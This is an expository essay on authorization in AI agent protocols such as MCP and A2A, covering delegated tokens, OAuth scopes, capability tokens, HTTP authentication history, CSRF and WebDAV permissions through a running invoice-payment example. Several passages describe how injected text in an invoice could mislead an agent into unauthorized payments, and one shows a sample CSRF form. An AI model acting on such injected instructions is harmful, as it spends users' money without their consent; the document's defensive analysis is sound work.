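The easiest way to delegate is for the assistant to forward its own bank token, which gives the bookkeeping agent the same authority as the assistant (A1 = A0). Attenuation holds because the authority has not grown, but least privilege fails. If injected text in the invoice misleads the bookkeeping agent, it can pay any saved supplier up to 5,000 euros. The bank's log records the payment as the assistant's, and the bank can't cut off the bookkeeping agent without cancelling the assistant's token too. If the bookkeeping agent forwards the token to the payment agent, that agent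 also gets the same authority.

MCP's rule that a token works only at its intended server would not help, because all three agents would use the token at the same bank. A better defense is to tie the token to a private key that the assistant keeps. The bank then requires proof with each request that the sender has the key, so an agent without the key can't use a forwarded copy of the token.

Now suppose the bookkeeping agent receives a separate token that covers only A1. The bank refuses a payment of 4,800 euros or a payment to another supplier, even if the invoice has misled the agent. The bank can also cancel this token without cancelling the assistant's. But someone has to know the amount and the payee before delegating. If the agent discovers that the invoice omitted sales tax, it has to request more authority, which is what the paused state is for.

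In a third arrangement, the bookkeeping agent uses a bank credential that the accounting firm already holds for all its customers, instead of the user's token. A2A agents do not expose their tools to clients, so the assistant would not detect this. Every token in the chain would be valid, but the bookkeeping agent's authority would come from the firm and could be far larger than A0. If someone tricked the agent into paying the wrong bill, it would be a confused deputy.

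Attenuation also doesn't limit the total that several agents can spend. An assistant with a 500-euro limit could give two agents permission to spend 480 euros each. Each permission is below the assistant's own limit, but together the agents could spend 960 euros. Someone, most likely the bank, has to keep a running total of what they spend.

### Tokens that record or limit a chain

OAuth token exchange, the published standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, can produce the separate token. The bookkeeping agent presents the assistant's token and its own credential to the bank's authorization server, which returns a new one. The new token can name the user and everyone who has acted for the user. After the payment agent makes a similar exchange, part of its token might read:

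```
"sub": "account-holder",
"scope": "payments:write",
"act": {
  "sub": "payment-agent",
  "act": {
    "sub": "bookkeeping-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "office-assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outermost `act`, short for actor, names the current holder, and the nested ones record earlier holders. Under the standard, only the current actor counts in access decisions. In this example, the nested entries do not restrict access, because all three agents could have held the same `payments:write` scope. The authorization server can issue a narrower scope at each exchange, but the standard does not require it to. Every agent also needs a relationship with the bank's authorization server, which is a demanding requirement for companies that have never dealt with one another.

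Transaction Tokens, which an IETF working group is still drafting, carry fixed information about a request as it passes from service to service. They are meant for a single trust domain, such as the bank's own internal systems. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) reports that a related draft adds fields for the agent and the party it acts for, but has no rules for narrowing the permission as the request moves between services. The bank could use these tokens to track the payment after it arrives, but they would not cover the earlier steps between the user, the accounting firm and the payments company.

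Capability tokens let the holder narrow a token without contacting the issuer. Macaroons, which date from 2014, do this with HMAC, a function that turns a secret key and a text into a short code:

```
s0 = HMAC(K, token ID)
s1 = HMAC(s0, "only this supplier, at most 480 euros")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "only in the next ten minutes")
```

The bank keeps the key K and gives the assistant s0. The assistant computes s1 and passes it to the bookkeeping agent with the text of the restriction. The bookkeeping agent can add a restriction by computing s2, but it can't remove one, because it can't compute s0 from s1. The bank recomputes the chain from K and checks each restriction. Anyone who verifies a macaroon this way needs K, and anyone with K can forge one. That is tolerable if only the bank checks macaroons, but not if several companies do.

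Biscuit, a newer format with libraries in several programming languages, uses public-key signatures, so a verifier needs no secret. Each holder appends a signed block, with restrictions written in a small logic language. Biscuit is only a token format, so two companies that use it still have to agree on how to find each other's keys and where to put the token in an A2A message.

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP) adds delegation rules to Biscuit tokens. A token's first block sets the permitted tools, a budget, an expiry time and a maximum number of delegations. Each agent that delegates must add a block that names the recipient, keeps or narrows the permissions and gives a reason. The recipient's server checks all the blocks together. In A2A, agents send the token in the task's metadata.

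The measurements suggest that speed is no obstacle to using AIP. Each delegation added 340 to 380 bytes. A token with five delegations stayed under 2.5 kilobytes, and checking it took less than a millisecond. In ten runs where one agent delegated to another using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP accounted for 2.35 milliseconds of an average 2.75 seconds. Prakash ran all the tests on one computer and did not compare AIP with a working OAuth system.

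In the security tests, AIP rejected all 600 attempted attacks, 100 of each of six types. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four types but missed delegating more times than allowed and delegating without giving a reason, because they have no rules against either. The test shows that AIP's software applies AIP's rules, which is useful, but it provides less evidence of how AIP would fare against an attacker who stays within the permissions granted. Prakash places such misuse outside the protocol's scope.

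AIP would also leave part of the invoice problem unsolved. Each token sets a budget limit, but the verifier doesn't add up spending, so a bookkeeping agent with a 480-euro token might pay the same invoice twice. The first version also relies mainly on tokens that expire within an hour, and its software doesn't check for revoked keys.

OAuth token exchange can record the original delegation chain in nested actor entries, so Prakash goes too far in citing the lack of such a record as one reason OAuth falls short. The IETF draft *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026) builds on those entries and adds optional fields for the depth and origin of a delegation. The stronger argument for capability tokens is that they let an agent narrow its authority without contacting a central server.

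In AGNTCY's task-based access control, an administrator writes rules that allow an agent's calls to named tools, deny them or require human approval. The system applies the rules at the time of each call, so a change can take effect before the agent's token expires. Despite the name, the rules attach to the agent and not to one task, so the authority they give is standing authority. A rule might let the payment agent call `send_payment` with human approval, but it would not tie that approval to task 2.

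AGNTCY acknowledges that it does not yet have the operation declaration, a link between its approval rules and A2A's paused state, or a finished format for a permission that names the task, the agent, the action and an expiry time. Without these, its rules take effect at MCP servers, where requests name a tool, and the handover from the assistant to the bookkeeping agent goes unchecked.

### MCP and A2A compared

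*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) scores five protocols on six functions (membership, deliberation, voting, recording dissent, escalation to humans and audit). MCP and A2A each received 1 point out of 12. Most of these functions concern groups of agents making joint decisions, so the low scores are weak evidence about how either protocol handles individual permissions, such as whether an agent may pay an invoice. The paper also rates human escalation as entirely absent from A2A, which seems too harsh. A2A has a mechanism for passing an approval request to a person, although it doesn't specify when an agent must use it, and this would count as partial support under the paper's own criteria.

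For authorization, a narrower comparison is more informative:

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| **Messages** | Standard format; each call names a tool and its inputs | Standard format; no field names the operation |
| **Discovery** | Servers list their tools; a metadata file points to the authorization server | Agent Cards list skills and, optionally, authentication methods |
| **Identity** | A web address can identify the client; outside systems identify the user | Outside systems identify the client and the user; card signatures are optional |
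| **Credential acquisition** | A detailed OAuth procedure, in an optional part | Outside the protocol |
| **Permission meaning** | Each server defines its scopes | Each agent defines its authorization model |
| **Delegation** | Servers must not forward a client's token; no rule compares permissions | Approval requests can travel up a chain; no rule compares permissions |
| **Revocation** | Advice to use short-lived tokens | Advice to support revocation, with no common method |

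Standards largely settle how a client verifies a server's web domain, using the same certificates that protect ordinary websites, and they define formats for presenting credentials. But the A2A specification keeps identity information out of its own messages and relies on whichever authentication system the server has chosen, so identity is less settled than people often assume.

The calling agent's identity is much less settled. The IETF draft *AAuth-Protocol* (2026) notes that an OAuth client has no independent identity, because each authorization server issues its own identifier. The bookkeeping agent might be client 4417 at the bank and `ledger-agent` at the payments company, with nothing connecting the two. MCP now recommends using web addresses as client identifiers, which would help, but the IETF has not finished that standard. AGNTCY offers signed badges that let a company verify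 who published an agent, but the company still has to decide whether it trusts the issuer. The A2A project's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* (2026) supports presenting signed credentials during a task.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that current protocols can show that an agent had technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. If the 480 euros go to the wrong account, a perfect record of what the three agents did would not settle whether the user, the accounting firm or the payments company has to repay the money.

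## HTTP: a standard refusal without a standard policy

The Hypertext Transfer Protocol (HTTP), which carries requests between web browsers and servers, has had a standard way to refuse a request since 1996 but has never had one for describing who may do what. MCP takes its 401 and 403 refusals from HTTP, which makes HTTP the closest precedent for the same omission in agent protocols.

### The challenge and the realm

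Suppose the accounting firm keeps its invoices on a website. Anna, a trainee, may read them, but only a partner may approve them. Under the rules that Berners-Lee (1996), in *HTTP/1.0*, set out, Anna's visit might look like this:

```
GET /invoices/2291 HTTP/1.0

HTTP/1.0 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Basic realm="Invoices"

GET /invoices/2291 HTTP/1.0
Authorization: Basic YW5uYTpzZWNyZXQ=

HTTP/1.0 200 OK
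```

The 401 reply is a challenge that tells the browser what kind of credentials to send. The browser asks Anna for a name and password and repeats the request. The string after `Basic` is `anna:secret` in base64, which anyone can decode. Berners-Lee calls this scheme non-secure but still asks clients to support it, because servers use it.

If Anna now tries to approve the invoice, the browser sends the same credentials and the server replies with 403 Forbidden. A partner would get the same challenge, send credentials in the same format and succeed. Nothing in the messages explains the difference, because the rule about partners exists only on the firm's server.

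The realm is the closest HTTP comes to naming a permission. Together with the server's address, it identifies a group of pages that share credentials, and each group can have its own "authorization database". HTTP doesn't define what that database contains. The browser treats `Invoices` as an opaque string and can only check whether it matches another realm on the same server. If it does, the browser can reuse Anna's credentials without asking her again.

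The names have confused people ever since. "401 Unauthorized" and the `Authorization` field are both about authentication, while 403 reports a lack of permission. MDN's *401 Unauthorized*, a page in a widely used reference for web developers, still explains the difference. The meaning of 403 has also shifted. In 1996 it meant that authorization would not help and that the client should not repeat the request. Fielding's 2014 revision also recommends 403 when credentials are valid but insufficient for access. MCP's step-up procedure depends on this later meaning, since a client that receives a 403 can try again with a broader token.

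The `From` field in HTTP/1.0 contains the email address of the person the software is acting for, who accepts responsibility for what it does. Berners-Lee wanted robots in particular to include it, so that a site could contact whoever ran them. But a client could enter any address, and Berners-Lee warned against using the field to control access.

*HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the current standard, keeps the challenge, the credentials and the realm, but after 26 years HTTP still has no field that specifies what Anna may do.

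### Cookies and forged requests

Basic authentication suited few commercial sites because the browser sent the password with every request, the site couldn't design its own login page, and there was no standard way to log out. HTTP allowed sites to use something else, and most chose cookies. Lou Montulli invented cookies at the browser company Netscape in 1994 so that a site could remember things like the contents of a shopping cart. When a site uses a cookie for logins, the server checks the user's password once and sends back a random session number. The browser stores the number and attaches it to later requests to that site, and the server treats those requests as coming from the user.

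The browser originally did this no matter which site's page had triggered the request. Suppose the user is logged in to the bank and opens an unrelated page that contains a hidden form:

```
<form action="https://bank.example/pay" method="post">
  <input type="hidden" name="payee" value="attacker">
  <input type="hidden" name="amount" value="480.00">
</form>
```

A script on the page submits the form, and the browser adds the bank's cookie. The bank receives a payment order that appears to come from a customer with a valid session. This attack, cross-site request forgery (CSRF), got its name in 2001. The attacker never sees the cookie and usually can't read the bank's reply, but needs neither, because the browser acts as a confused deputy and sends the attacker's request with the customer's authority.

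The 1996 standard contained part of a defense. Berners-Lee warned that a browser represents its user and should alert the user to actions with unexpected consequences. By convention, GET requests should only retrieve information, so browsers could treat other requests, such as POST, with more care. Another field, `Referer`, could tell the bank which page a request came from. But Berners-Lee also recommended letting users turn it off for privacy, so a bank that required it would have turned away some honest customers.

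Sites later began to put a random token in each of their forms and to reject any submission without it. A hostile page can't read the bank's form, so it can't copy the token. This works well, but each site or programming framework had to add it separately, and a site that missed even one form could still be attacked.

The other repair changed the browser. The `SameSite` attribute lets a site tell the browser when to withhold a cookie. `Strict` withholds it from all requests that start on another site, while `Lax` makes an exception for ordinary links. Chrome added support in 2016 and began treating cookies without the attribute as `Lax` in 2020, 26 years after Montulli's invention. `Lax` relies on the convention that GET requests don't change anything, so a bank that makes payments in response to a link remains exposed. The attribute also doesn't protect Basic credentials, which browsers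 resend automatically.

The CSRF attack succeeded because the bank had no evidence that the customer had chosen this payment. The lack of standard permissions was not the cause, since the customer was entitled to make the payment and even a perfect list of who may do what would have allowed it. A permission that named the payee and the amount would have stopped the forged form.

An MCP client's own code adds the access token to its requests, so a hostile web page can't use the token in quite this way, although prompt injection can have a similar effect.

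### WebDAV's standard permissions

One group did try to standardize the permissions themselves. WebDAV is an extension of HTTP for editing and organizing files on a web server. *WebDAV ACL* (Clemm, Hopkins and colleagues, 2000), a draft from October 2000, already defined users and privileges. The access control standard appeared in May 2004, so the work took at least three and a half years. Nottingham (2004), in *WebDAV Access Control Protocol*, called the result "great".

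The standard, by Clemm, Reschke and colleagues (2004), in *Web Distributed Authoring and Versioning (WebDAV) Access Control Protocol*, gives common names to privileges and ties them to particular requests:

| Request | Privilege required |
|---|---|
| Read a file (GET) | `read` on the file |
| Replace an existing file (PUT) | `write-content` on the file |
| Add a new file (PUT) | `bind` on the folder |
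| Delete a file (DELETE) | `unbind` on the folder |
| Change who has access (ACL) | `write-acl` on the file or folder |

Some privileges contain others. `write` must contain `write-content`, `bind` and `unbind`, and `read` must not contain `write`. Each server publishes its full tree of privileges, including any it has added, so a client can work out whether one permission includes another on that server. OAuth scopes provide no standard way to do this. The same comparison could help check attenuation.

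Every file or folder has an access control list. Each entry grants or denies privileges to a user or group, and a client with `write-acl` can replace the editable entries. To give Anna read access, the firm could include this one:

```
<D:ace>
  <D:principal>
    <D:href>https://files.example/users/anna</D:href>
  </D:principal>
  <D:grant><D:privilege><D:read/></D:privilege></D:grant>
</D:ace>
```

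The server goes through the list in order until the entries have granted every privilege the request needs. It refuses the request if it first reaches the end of the list or an entry that denies a privilege not yet granted. So if the next entry denies trainees everything, Anna can still read the file, but not if the two entries are swapped. Some servers require all denials to come first, and others don't accept denials at all, so a client has to handle each variation.

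WebDAV's refusals are more informative than HTTP's because a 403 reply must name the file or folder and a missing privilege. For example, someone who can't move a file might learn that they need the `unbind` privilege on the old folder and `bind` on the new one.

Even so, the common names don't fully determine what a user can do. Clemm and colleagues let servers add their own privileges, and they warn that holding every privilege in the table does not guarantee access. They also don't specify how a server sets the permissions on a new file, so a user might create one that the wrong people can open.

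Ordinary file-sharing programs made little use of this. SabreDAV, a WebDAV server library, could enforce the permissions, but its *ACL* documentation reports that none of the standard clients its developer tested supported them. *WebDAV Resource Sharing* (Pot, Daboo and York, 2016) states that client developers avoided the standard because it was complex. Many servers used it to report permissions but not to let clients change them. The standard also had no way for one user to invite another to share something.

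Pot and colleagues proposed a simpler choice of read, read-write or no access, along with invitations. Their draft expired in December 2016 without becoming a standard, but developers used it anyway. In *Implement DAV folder sharing based on draft-pot-webdav-resource-sharing standard* (2024), machniak describes adding it to the Kolab groupware system. Kolab would keep the 2004 standard as an option but not use it in its own setups, because that standard doesn't cover how users discover shared folders.

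Reschke (2021), who co-wrote the 2004 standard, said in a mailing-list message that it could "be considered dead" as far as he could tell. Evert Pot replied that calendar and contacts software used part of it quite a bit. Pot also created SabreDAV and co-wrote the simpler draft, which means much of this evidence comes from one developer's experience. None of it measures use across the web. Still, the sources agree that the standard survived in calendar and contacts software.

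Calendars are the clearest case. *Calendaring Extensions to WebDAV (CalDAV)* (Daboo, Desruisseaux and Dusseault, 2007) requires calendar servers to support WebDAV's permissions and a new one, `read-free-busy`, which lets colleagues see when someone is busy without seeing the details of each appointment. The standard can define this permission because calendar programs already share definitions of what an appointment is and when it makes someone busy. General file servers have no comparable definitions for the contents of their files.

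### Robots.txt as a request

Some sites publish their wishes without enforcing them. Martijn Koster came up with robots.txt in 1994 after crawlers, programs that fetch web pages automatically, overwhelmed his site, according to *The case for the robots exclusion protocol*, a paper in the IETF's archive. The accounting firm's file might contain:

```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /invoices/
```

This is a request for all crawlers to stay out of the invoice folder, but it does not block them. *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (Koster, Illyes and colleagues, 2022), the first formal standard for the file, says that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and that crawlers "are requested to honor" them. A draft from that June, IETF's *REP* (2022), used the stronger phrase "expected to obey".

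Under the standard, a crawler "must" follow the rules it finds, but this binds only crawlers that choose to conform, and each crawler supplies its own name. Relying on the file to keep crawlers out of the invoice folder can make the folder less secure, because the file is public and lists the folder's address. Koster and colleagues tell site owners who want to control access to use a security measure such as HTTP authentication.

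People can also read too much into a missing rule. If no rule matches an address, the standard classes it as "allowed", and a crawler may fetch anything on the site if the server replies that robots.txt doesn't exist. That is a sensible default for crawling public pages, but it doesn't show that the owner has agreed to anything, least of all to how the crawler's operator later uses the pages. *The case for the robots exclusion protocol* nevertheless presents robots.txt and a related proposal as a way to issue "access directives" and control how crawlers' operators use the material. The firm would make the same mistake if it relied on MCP's `destructiveHint` to stop a payment.

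### What browsers didn't need to know

Leaving policy to each site made HTTP useful for very different purposes. A news site can serve its pages to everyone and never send a 401. A bank can require a second signature above 5,000 euros and change that limit overnight without waiting for a new browser. Private APIs use the same `Authorization` field for access tokens, which OAuth introduced long after 1996. If HTTP had fixed a list of permissions in 1996, the list would probably have covered reading and editing documents, and banks would still have needed their own system.

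Because HTTP has no standard authorization policy, every site writes its own checks and can get them wrong. A user also can't set one rule, such as "never pay more than 500 euros", and have every site apply it. Often the first sign that a client lacks permission is a refusal from the server.

When a person uses a browser, the page makes up for much of this. The bank's page shows the supplier and the 480 euros beside the payment button, and the bank decides whether to accept the payment, so the browser doesn't have to understand the payment or the bank's rules. An agent's client has a harder job because it must choose an action on the user's behalf from descriptions that other companies wrote. HTTP's success is therefore good evidence for letting the bank set its own rules, but weaker evidence for leaving the client unable to find out what its token permits. WebDAV let a client request the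 current user's privileges from the server and gray out the buttons that would not work, and this permission reporting was the part of the standard that many servers kept.

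## OAuth: a standard way to grant permissions that each service defines

Unlike HTTP, OAuth has a field for what a user may do. The field is called `scope`, and each service defines what goes in it. MCP's authorization rules use OAuth, so they have the same field and also lack a shared vocabulary for it.

### From shared passwords to OAuth 2.0

In the mid-2000s, a new social network might ask for a user's email password to look for friends in the address book. As Hardt explains, the outside service had to store that password, typically as readable text, and a break-in there exposed everything the password protected. Hardt illustrates the alternative, OAuth, with a service that prints photos from a photo-sharing site. The user logs in to a server that the photo site trusts, and this server gives the printing service a token for the photos.

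A small group of web developers, including engineers at Twitter, published OAuth 1.0 in late 2007. An application signed every request with two secrets, its own and one that came with the token. The standard had no field for how much access an application would get, so services such as Google added their own. When the work moved to the IETF, an interview in IETF Journal's *Bringing OAuth to the IETF* described OAuth as mainly a guide to best current practices and not yet strong on interoperability.

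The IETF published OAuth 2.0, which is not compatible with the first version, in October 2012. Applications no longer have to sign their requests, and the usual token is a bearer token, which works for anyone who holds it. The standard also has separate procedures for different situations, such as a website whose server can keep a secret, or a program that acts on its own behalf. In one of them, the application still collects the user's password, but is supposed to use it only once, to get a token.

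MCP's rules rely on OAuth 2.1, an unfinished draft that drops the password procedure. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) was still a working-group draft in its 3 September version, with a target of December 2026 for sending it to the committee that approves IETF standards. Its introduction replaces the photo printer example with a financial management service that reads a customer's transaction history at a bank.

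### A field for almost any string

Under section 3.3 of the 2012 standard, a scope value is a list of case-sensitive strings separated by spaces, so `payments:write` and `Payments:Write` are different scopes. A string can contain any printable ASCII character except a space, a double quotation mark or a backslash. The authorization server defines the strings, so a bank could give its payment scope any name that follows these rules. The order of the strings doesn't matter, and each one adds to the access that the others give.

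Let m(s) be the set of actions that a particular service allows for scope s. A token with scopes s1 to sn then permits:

**P = m(s1) ∪ m(s2) ∪ … ∪ m(sn)**

Under OAuth, an application that requests several scopes asks for the combined access of all of them, but each service defines what its own scopes permit. Because scopes only add access, an application can't combine two of them to request "payments, except abroad". The bank would have to create a single scope with that meaning. A developer who has learned what one bank's scopes permit still has to learn the next bank's.

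The authorization server has few other duties. It may ignore some or all of the scopes an application requests, but if it grants different ones, it has to tell the application which. If the application requests none, the server either applies a default or refuses the request. It "should" document its scopes, which in practice means a web page for developers.

Some familiar services show how far the meanings can differ:

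| Service | Scope | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Strava (exercise tracking) | `read` | Public profiles, routes and similar data; private data needs other scopes |
| Mastodon (social network) | `read` | Nearly everything the user can see, including private messages and the list of blocked accounts |
| Slack (workplace chat) | `channels:write` | Creating and managing channels; posting a message needs `chat:write` |
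| GitHub (software development) | `repo` | Reading and changing code in both public and private repositories |

An agent that assumed `read` meant the same thing at Mastodon as at Strava would badly underestimate the access it was requesting. At GitHub, a conventional OAuth application that only needs to read private code must also request permission to change it, because GitHub offers no narrower scope, so the developer can't apply least privilege. GitHub's newer kind of application can request read-only access, but through a separate permission system of GitHub's own design.

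Shared scopes do exist for one narrow purpose, access to a user's profile information. Hardt and colleagues point to OpenID Connect, a login standard built on OAuth, which defines these scopes. Its `email` scope covers the user's email address and whether the provider has verified it, at any provider that supports the scope. This works because the services already agree on what an email address is, which is much the same reason WebDAV's calendar permission works.

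An application may ask for broad permissions even when a narrower scope exists. According to a paper on OAuth consent by NCC Group, a security company, users often have to choose between granting excessive permissions and not using the application, so an application that people value can keep asking for too much. NCC Group therefore puts the responsibility on the service, which should define scopes around real uses. For instance, a contact manager might need the address book but not the text of the user's emails.

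In *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016), Hamza Harkous and colleagues examined a hundred popular Google Drive apps and found that around two-thirds had access to more data than they needed to function. The sample covers one service a decade ago, so it is weak evidence of the rate elsewhere. But these apps had fixed functions, so their developers could have worked out the necessary access in advance. That is harder with an office assistant, because its developers can't predict what users will ask for.

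### Eran Hammer's resignation

In section 1.8 of the 2012 standard, Hardt warns that a framework with so many optional parts is "likely to produce a wide range of non-interoperable implementations". The section also lists parts that the standard leaves partly or fully undefined, including how an application registers and how it finds the server's addresses. Without these, developers have to configure each application by hand for each server. Hardt expected later work to solve this with profiles, which are narrower specifications that settle the options left open.

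Eran Hammer, the lead author and editor of OAuth 2.0, resigned in June 2012 after three years and more than two dozen drafts, and withdrew from the list of authors. In July, Hammer published the essay *OAuth 2.0 and the Road to Hell* (Hammer, 2012), which describes the warning in section 1.8 and the change of name from "protocol" to "framework" as two of the compromises that ruined the standard.

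Hammer blamed a conflict between web developers and companies that sell to large organizations. The web developers wanted an improved OAuth 1.0, while the companies wanted something that would fit their existing systems with few changes. At an early meeting, one side asked for a procedure suited to browser applications, and the other asked for one based on SAML, a format for corporate logins. Most of the web developers left after the first year or so. According to Hammer, the result was so flexible that "pretty much anything can be called OAuth 2.0 compliant".

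The essay lists a dozen points on which the group could not agree. For example, the standard does not specify a type of token, require tokens to expire or limit extensions. Facebook was still using a draft from a year and a half earlier. Hammer saw no reason for it to update, because an application written for Facebook was unlikely to work with any other provider.

That list doesn't mention the meaning of scopes. Hammer called it a very short sample, so the omission doesn't prove much, but OAuth 1.0, the version Hammer preferred, had no scope field. The argument was mostly about how applications obtain and present tokens. Both sides seem to have assumed that each service would define its own permissions.

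Hannes Tschofenig, who co-chaired the working group, played down the dispute in a message to an IETF mailing list, writing that the editor had stepped down because the group disagreed with some design decisions, particularly one about security, and that this happens in other groups too. Tschofenig also said that web developers using OAuth would ideally take a ready-made library and add whatever their own application needed.

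There is a good case for the framework, partly based on Hammer's own account. A browser application and a corporate login system have different needs, and a protocol with one fixed procedure could not have served both. The extension points have also proved useful. When MCP's maintainers wanted employers to control access through their own login systems, they could build on OAuth's existing support for new kinds of grant.

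About two and a half years after the dispute, Parecki (2015) judged in *So you implemented an OAuth 2.0 API* that most implementations could not work with one another. But they were often similar enough that a developer moving between them had few new concepts to learn. That similarity was enough when a person read each service's documentation and wrote the connection by hand. It helps much less when an MCP client connects to a server for the first time while its user is waiting.

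Some of Hammer's predictions came true. OAuth 2.0 spread widely for lack of alternatives, and the 2.1 draft removes features that were later found to be insecure. But the OAuth brand did not decline, as MCP's use of it shows. Hammer had hoped for a ten-page profile, "a 2.1 that's really 1.5", but doubted that the IETF would produce one. The actual 2.1 draft is more than a hundred pages long.

The draft omits the earlier prediction of non-interoperable implementations. Hardt and colleagues still say that a few required components are undefined, but they now cite optional extensions for finding a server's addresses and registering an application automatically. So the IETF has spent much of the time since 2012 fixing the kinds of problem that Hammer complained about. But OAuth still doesn't define any scope values.

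### The invoice with a scope and with a detailed request

Suppose the office assistant again needs to pay the 480-euro invoice, and the bank has defined the scope `payments:write`. Without its security fields, the assistant's request would be:

```
GET /authorize?response_type=code
    &client_id=office-assistant
    &scope=payments:write
```

The bank's consent page can show the bank's own explanation of this scope, perhaps "Make payments from your accounts", but not the supplier or the amount, because the request doesn't contain them.

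A Rich Authorization Request, the structured alternative to a scope, goes in a field called `authorization_details`. A fuller request for the invoice would be:

```
[
  {
    "type": "payment_initiation",
    "locations": ["https://bank.example/payments"],
    "actions": ["initiate", "status"],
    "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "480.00" },
    "creditorName": "Supplier",
    "creditorAccount": { "iban": "(the supplier's account number)" },
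    "remittanceInformationUnstructured": "Invoice 2291"
  }
]
```

The request includes the payee and the amount, which the consent page can now show, and an `actions` field that lets the assistant start the payment and check on it. The examples from Lodderstedt and colleagues include a third action, `cancel`, which the assistant has left out because it doesn't need it. The bank must return the details it granted along with the token, so the assistant can check them against its request, although the bank may leave out some values.

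Leaving aside any limits the bank applies on its own, the two tokens compare as follows:

| Attempted payment | Token with `payments:write` | Token from the detailed request |
|---|---|---|
| 480 euros to the supplier | Allowed | Allowed |
| 4,800 euros to the supplier | Allowed | Refused |
| 480 euros to a different account | Allowed | Refused |
| 480 euros to the supplier again | Allowed | Depends on the bank |

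Even the detailed request in the last row leaves some terms undefined. Rich Authorization Requests standardizes the outer structure of the request, and `payment_initiation` is only an example of what an API designer might put in it. The standard doesn't define whether a permission to pay 480 euros covers one payment or one payment a day, whether `instructedAmount` is an exact figure or a maximum, or whether it includes the bank's fee. The table assumes, reasonably, that this bank treats the amount and the account number as limits, but the bank has to make that rule itself.

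A second bank could call the same type `credit_transfer` and put the figure in a field called `amount`. An assistant that sent it the request above would get an error, because an authorization server has to refuse any type or field it doesn't know. This protects the user, because if a bank ignored an unfamiliar field such as `maxAmount` and granted the rest, the user would lose the limit without noticing. But it also means the assistant needs separate instructions for each bank, as it does with scopes.

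The 2012 standard requires an authorization server to ignore request parameters it does not recognize, so a bank that had never added support for Rich Authorization Requests would ignore `authorization_details`. If the assistant had also included `payments:write`, as the newer standard allows, the bank would grant that broad scope and report no error. The assistant could detect the problem only by noticing that the reply contained no `authorization_details`. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that each API use either scopes or `authorization_details`, but not both, which would avoid this problem.

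The standard does offer a few common fields, such as `actions` and `datatypes`, that any kind of service can use. An object that contains several of these fields requests every combination of their values. Suppose the assistant needs to read invoices and write payment records at an accounting service. If it lists `read` and `write` under `actions` and `invoices` and `payments` under `datatypes`, it requests all four combinations, including permission to change invoices. To request only the two it needs, it has to send two objects. The common fields are optional, and each API still decides which values they can take and what those values mean.

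A service that knows its own definitions can compare permissions. Lodderstedt and colleagues describe an application that has permission to list accounts, read balances and make payments, and then asks for a token that can only list accounts. The server checks that the user approved this type of access, that the approved actions include listing accounts, and that the request covers no new locations. It can then issue the narrower token. The user's original approval stays the same, so the application may be able to get a token with full access later.

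To make these requests work across services, someone has to define types for each field of use. Payments experts must decide how to treat fees, repeat payments and failed transfers, while medical records experts have different questions to answer. Lodderstedt and colleagues recommend that an API shared by many servers use a web address as its type name, so that groups defining types separately don't choose the same name for different things. Banking and health organizations have written their own OAuth profiles, but a general standard for agents could not simply copy either one.

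### Two alternatives

User-Managed Access (UMA) extends OAuth. The Kantara Initiative, an identity industry group, published the current version in 2018. Ordinary OAuth mostly assumes that the person who owns the data is also the one using the application. With UMA, the owner can set rules in advance for requests from other people. For example, an owner might allow their accountant to read invoices. If the accountant's software requests an invoice without a token, the server that holds the invoices gets a ticket from the authorization server and passes it to the software. The software proves whatever the owner's rules require, then exchanges the ticket for a token.

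This could suit an agent that works while its user is asleep. But the service that holds the data still defines the scopes, so UMA changes when the owner decides but not which permissions they can grant. UMA has seen modest use. Keycloak, a popular open-source authorization server, supports it, and the UK's pensions dashboards use it to let people control who sees their pension information.

The Grant Negotiation and Authorization Protocol (GNAP), which the IETF published as RFC 9635 in October 2024, is a new design that isn't meant to be compatible with OAuth 2.0. An application first sends the server a structured request and its cryptographic key, and the two can then negotiate over several messages. Justin Richer worked on both GNAP and Rich Authorization Requests, and the requests in the two standards look much alike. In both, each API defines its own types.

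The best-known user of GNAP is Open Payments, a standard from the Interledger Foundation for sending money between accounts at different providers. It defines a permission called `outgoing-payment`, which can limit the amount sent. Any provider that follows Open Payments should understand an assistant's request for permission to spend up to 480 euros. That shared meaning comes from Open Payments, and GNAP only carries the request. Neither UMA nor GNAP has come close to replacing ordinary OAuth, which already has libraries and developers who know how to use it.

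### Static permissions and absent users

OAuth saves work mainly by having the authorization server apply the policy once, when it issues a token. As Hardt and colleagues explain, the resource server can then check the token without keeping its own copy of the policy or querying a central server about every request. This suits the photo printer, which needs the same access from day to day. But with the invoice, the user might approve the payment at nine and learn ten minutes later that the supplier has sent the wrong bill. If the token lasts for an hour and nobody revokes it, it still permits the payment until ten.

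The OAuth working group has begun to re-examine such assumptions. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, the identity consultant Heather Flanagan (2026) reports that the group held a series of online meetings in September 2026 and planned more for October. One question was whether long-standing assumptions still hold as authorization becomes more dynamic and software agents act with less direct human involvement. Flanagan warns that the proposals vary in maturity, and that discussion by the group doesn't make a proposal a standard.

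The group discussed stolen tokens at its meeting on 14 September. Flanagan compares a bearer token to cash, which a thief can spend as easily as the owner. OAuth already has one way to tie a token to a key that only the right software holds, and the group discussed a new one that uses standard signatures on HTTP messages. Either method would stop a thief who had copied the assistant's token but not its key, but wouldn't help if the assistant misread the invoice, because it would be using its own key and a token that allowed the payment.

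*OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a June 2026 draft by an author at Raiffeisen Bank International, deals more directly with what a permission contains. Zehavi notes that Rich Authorization Requests have no standard way to describe their types, so applications have to rely on private agreements with each service. Zehavi proposes letting applications look up these descriptions automatically. The draft also defines an error for requests with insufficient details, which includes structured information about how to fix the problem. If the assistant tried to pay the invoice with too little authority, the bank could tell it what kind of request to make, much as MCP's step-up procedure does for scopes.

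The assistant could learn from a machine-readable description that `instructedAmount` needs a currency and a number, but it might not learn whether the number is a maximum. Unlike conventional software, a language model could perhaps work that out from the bank's written documentation, but the limits of the permission would then depend on the model's interpretation.

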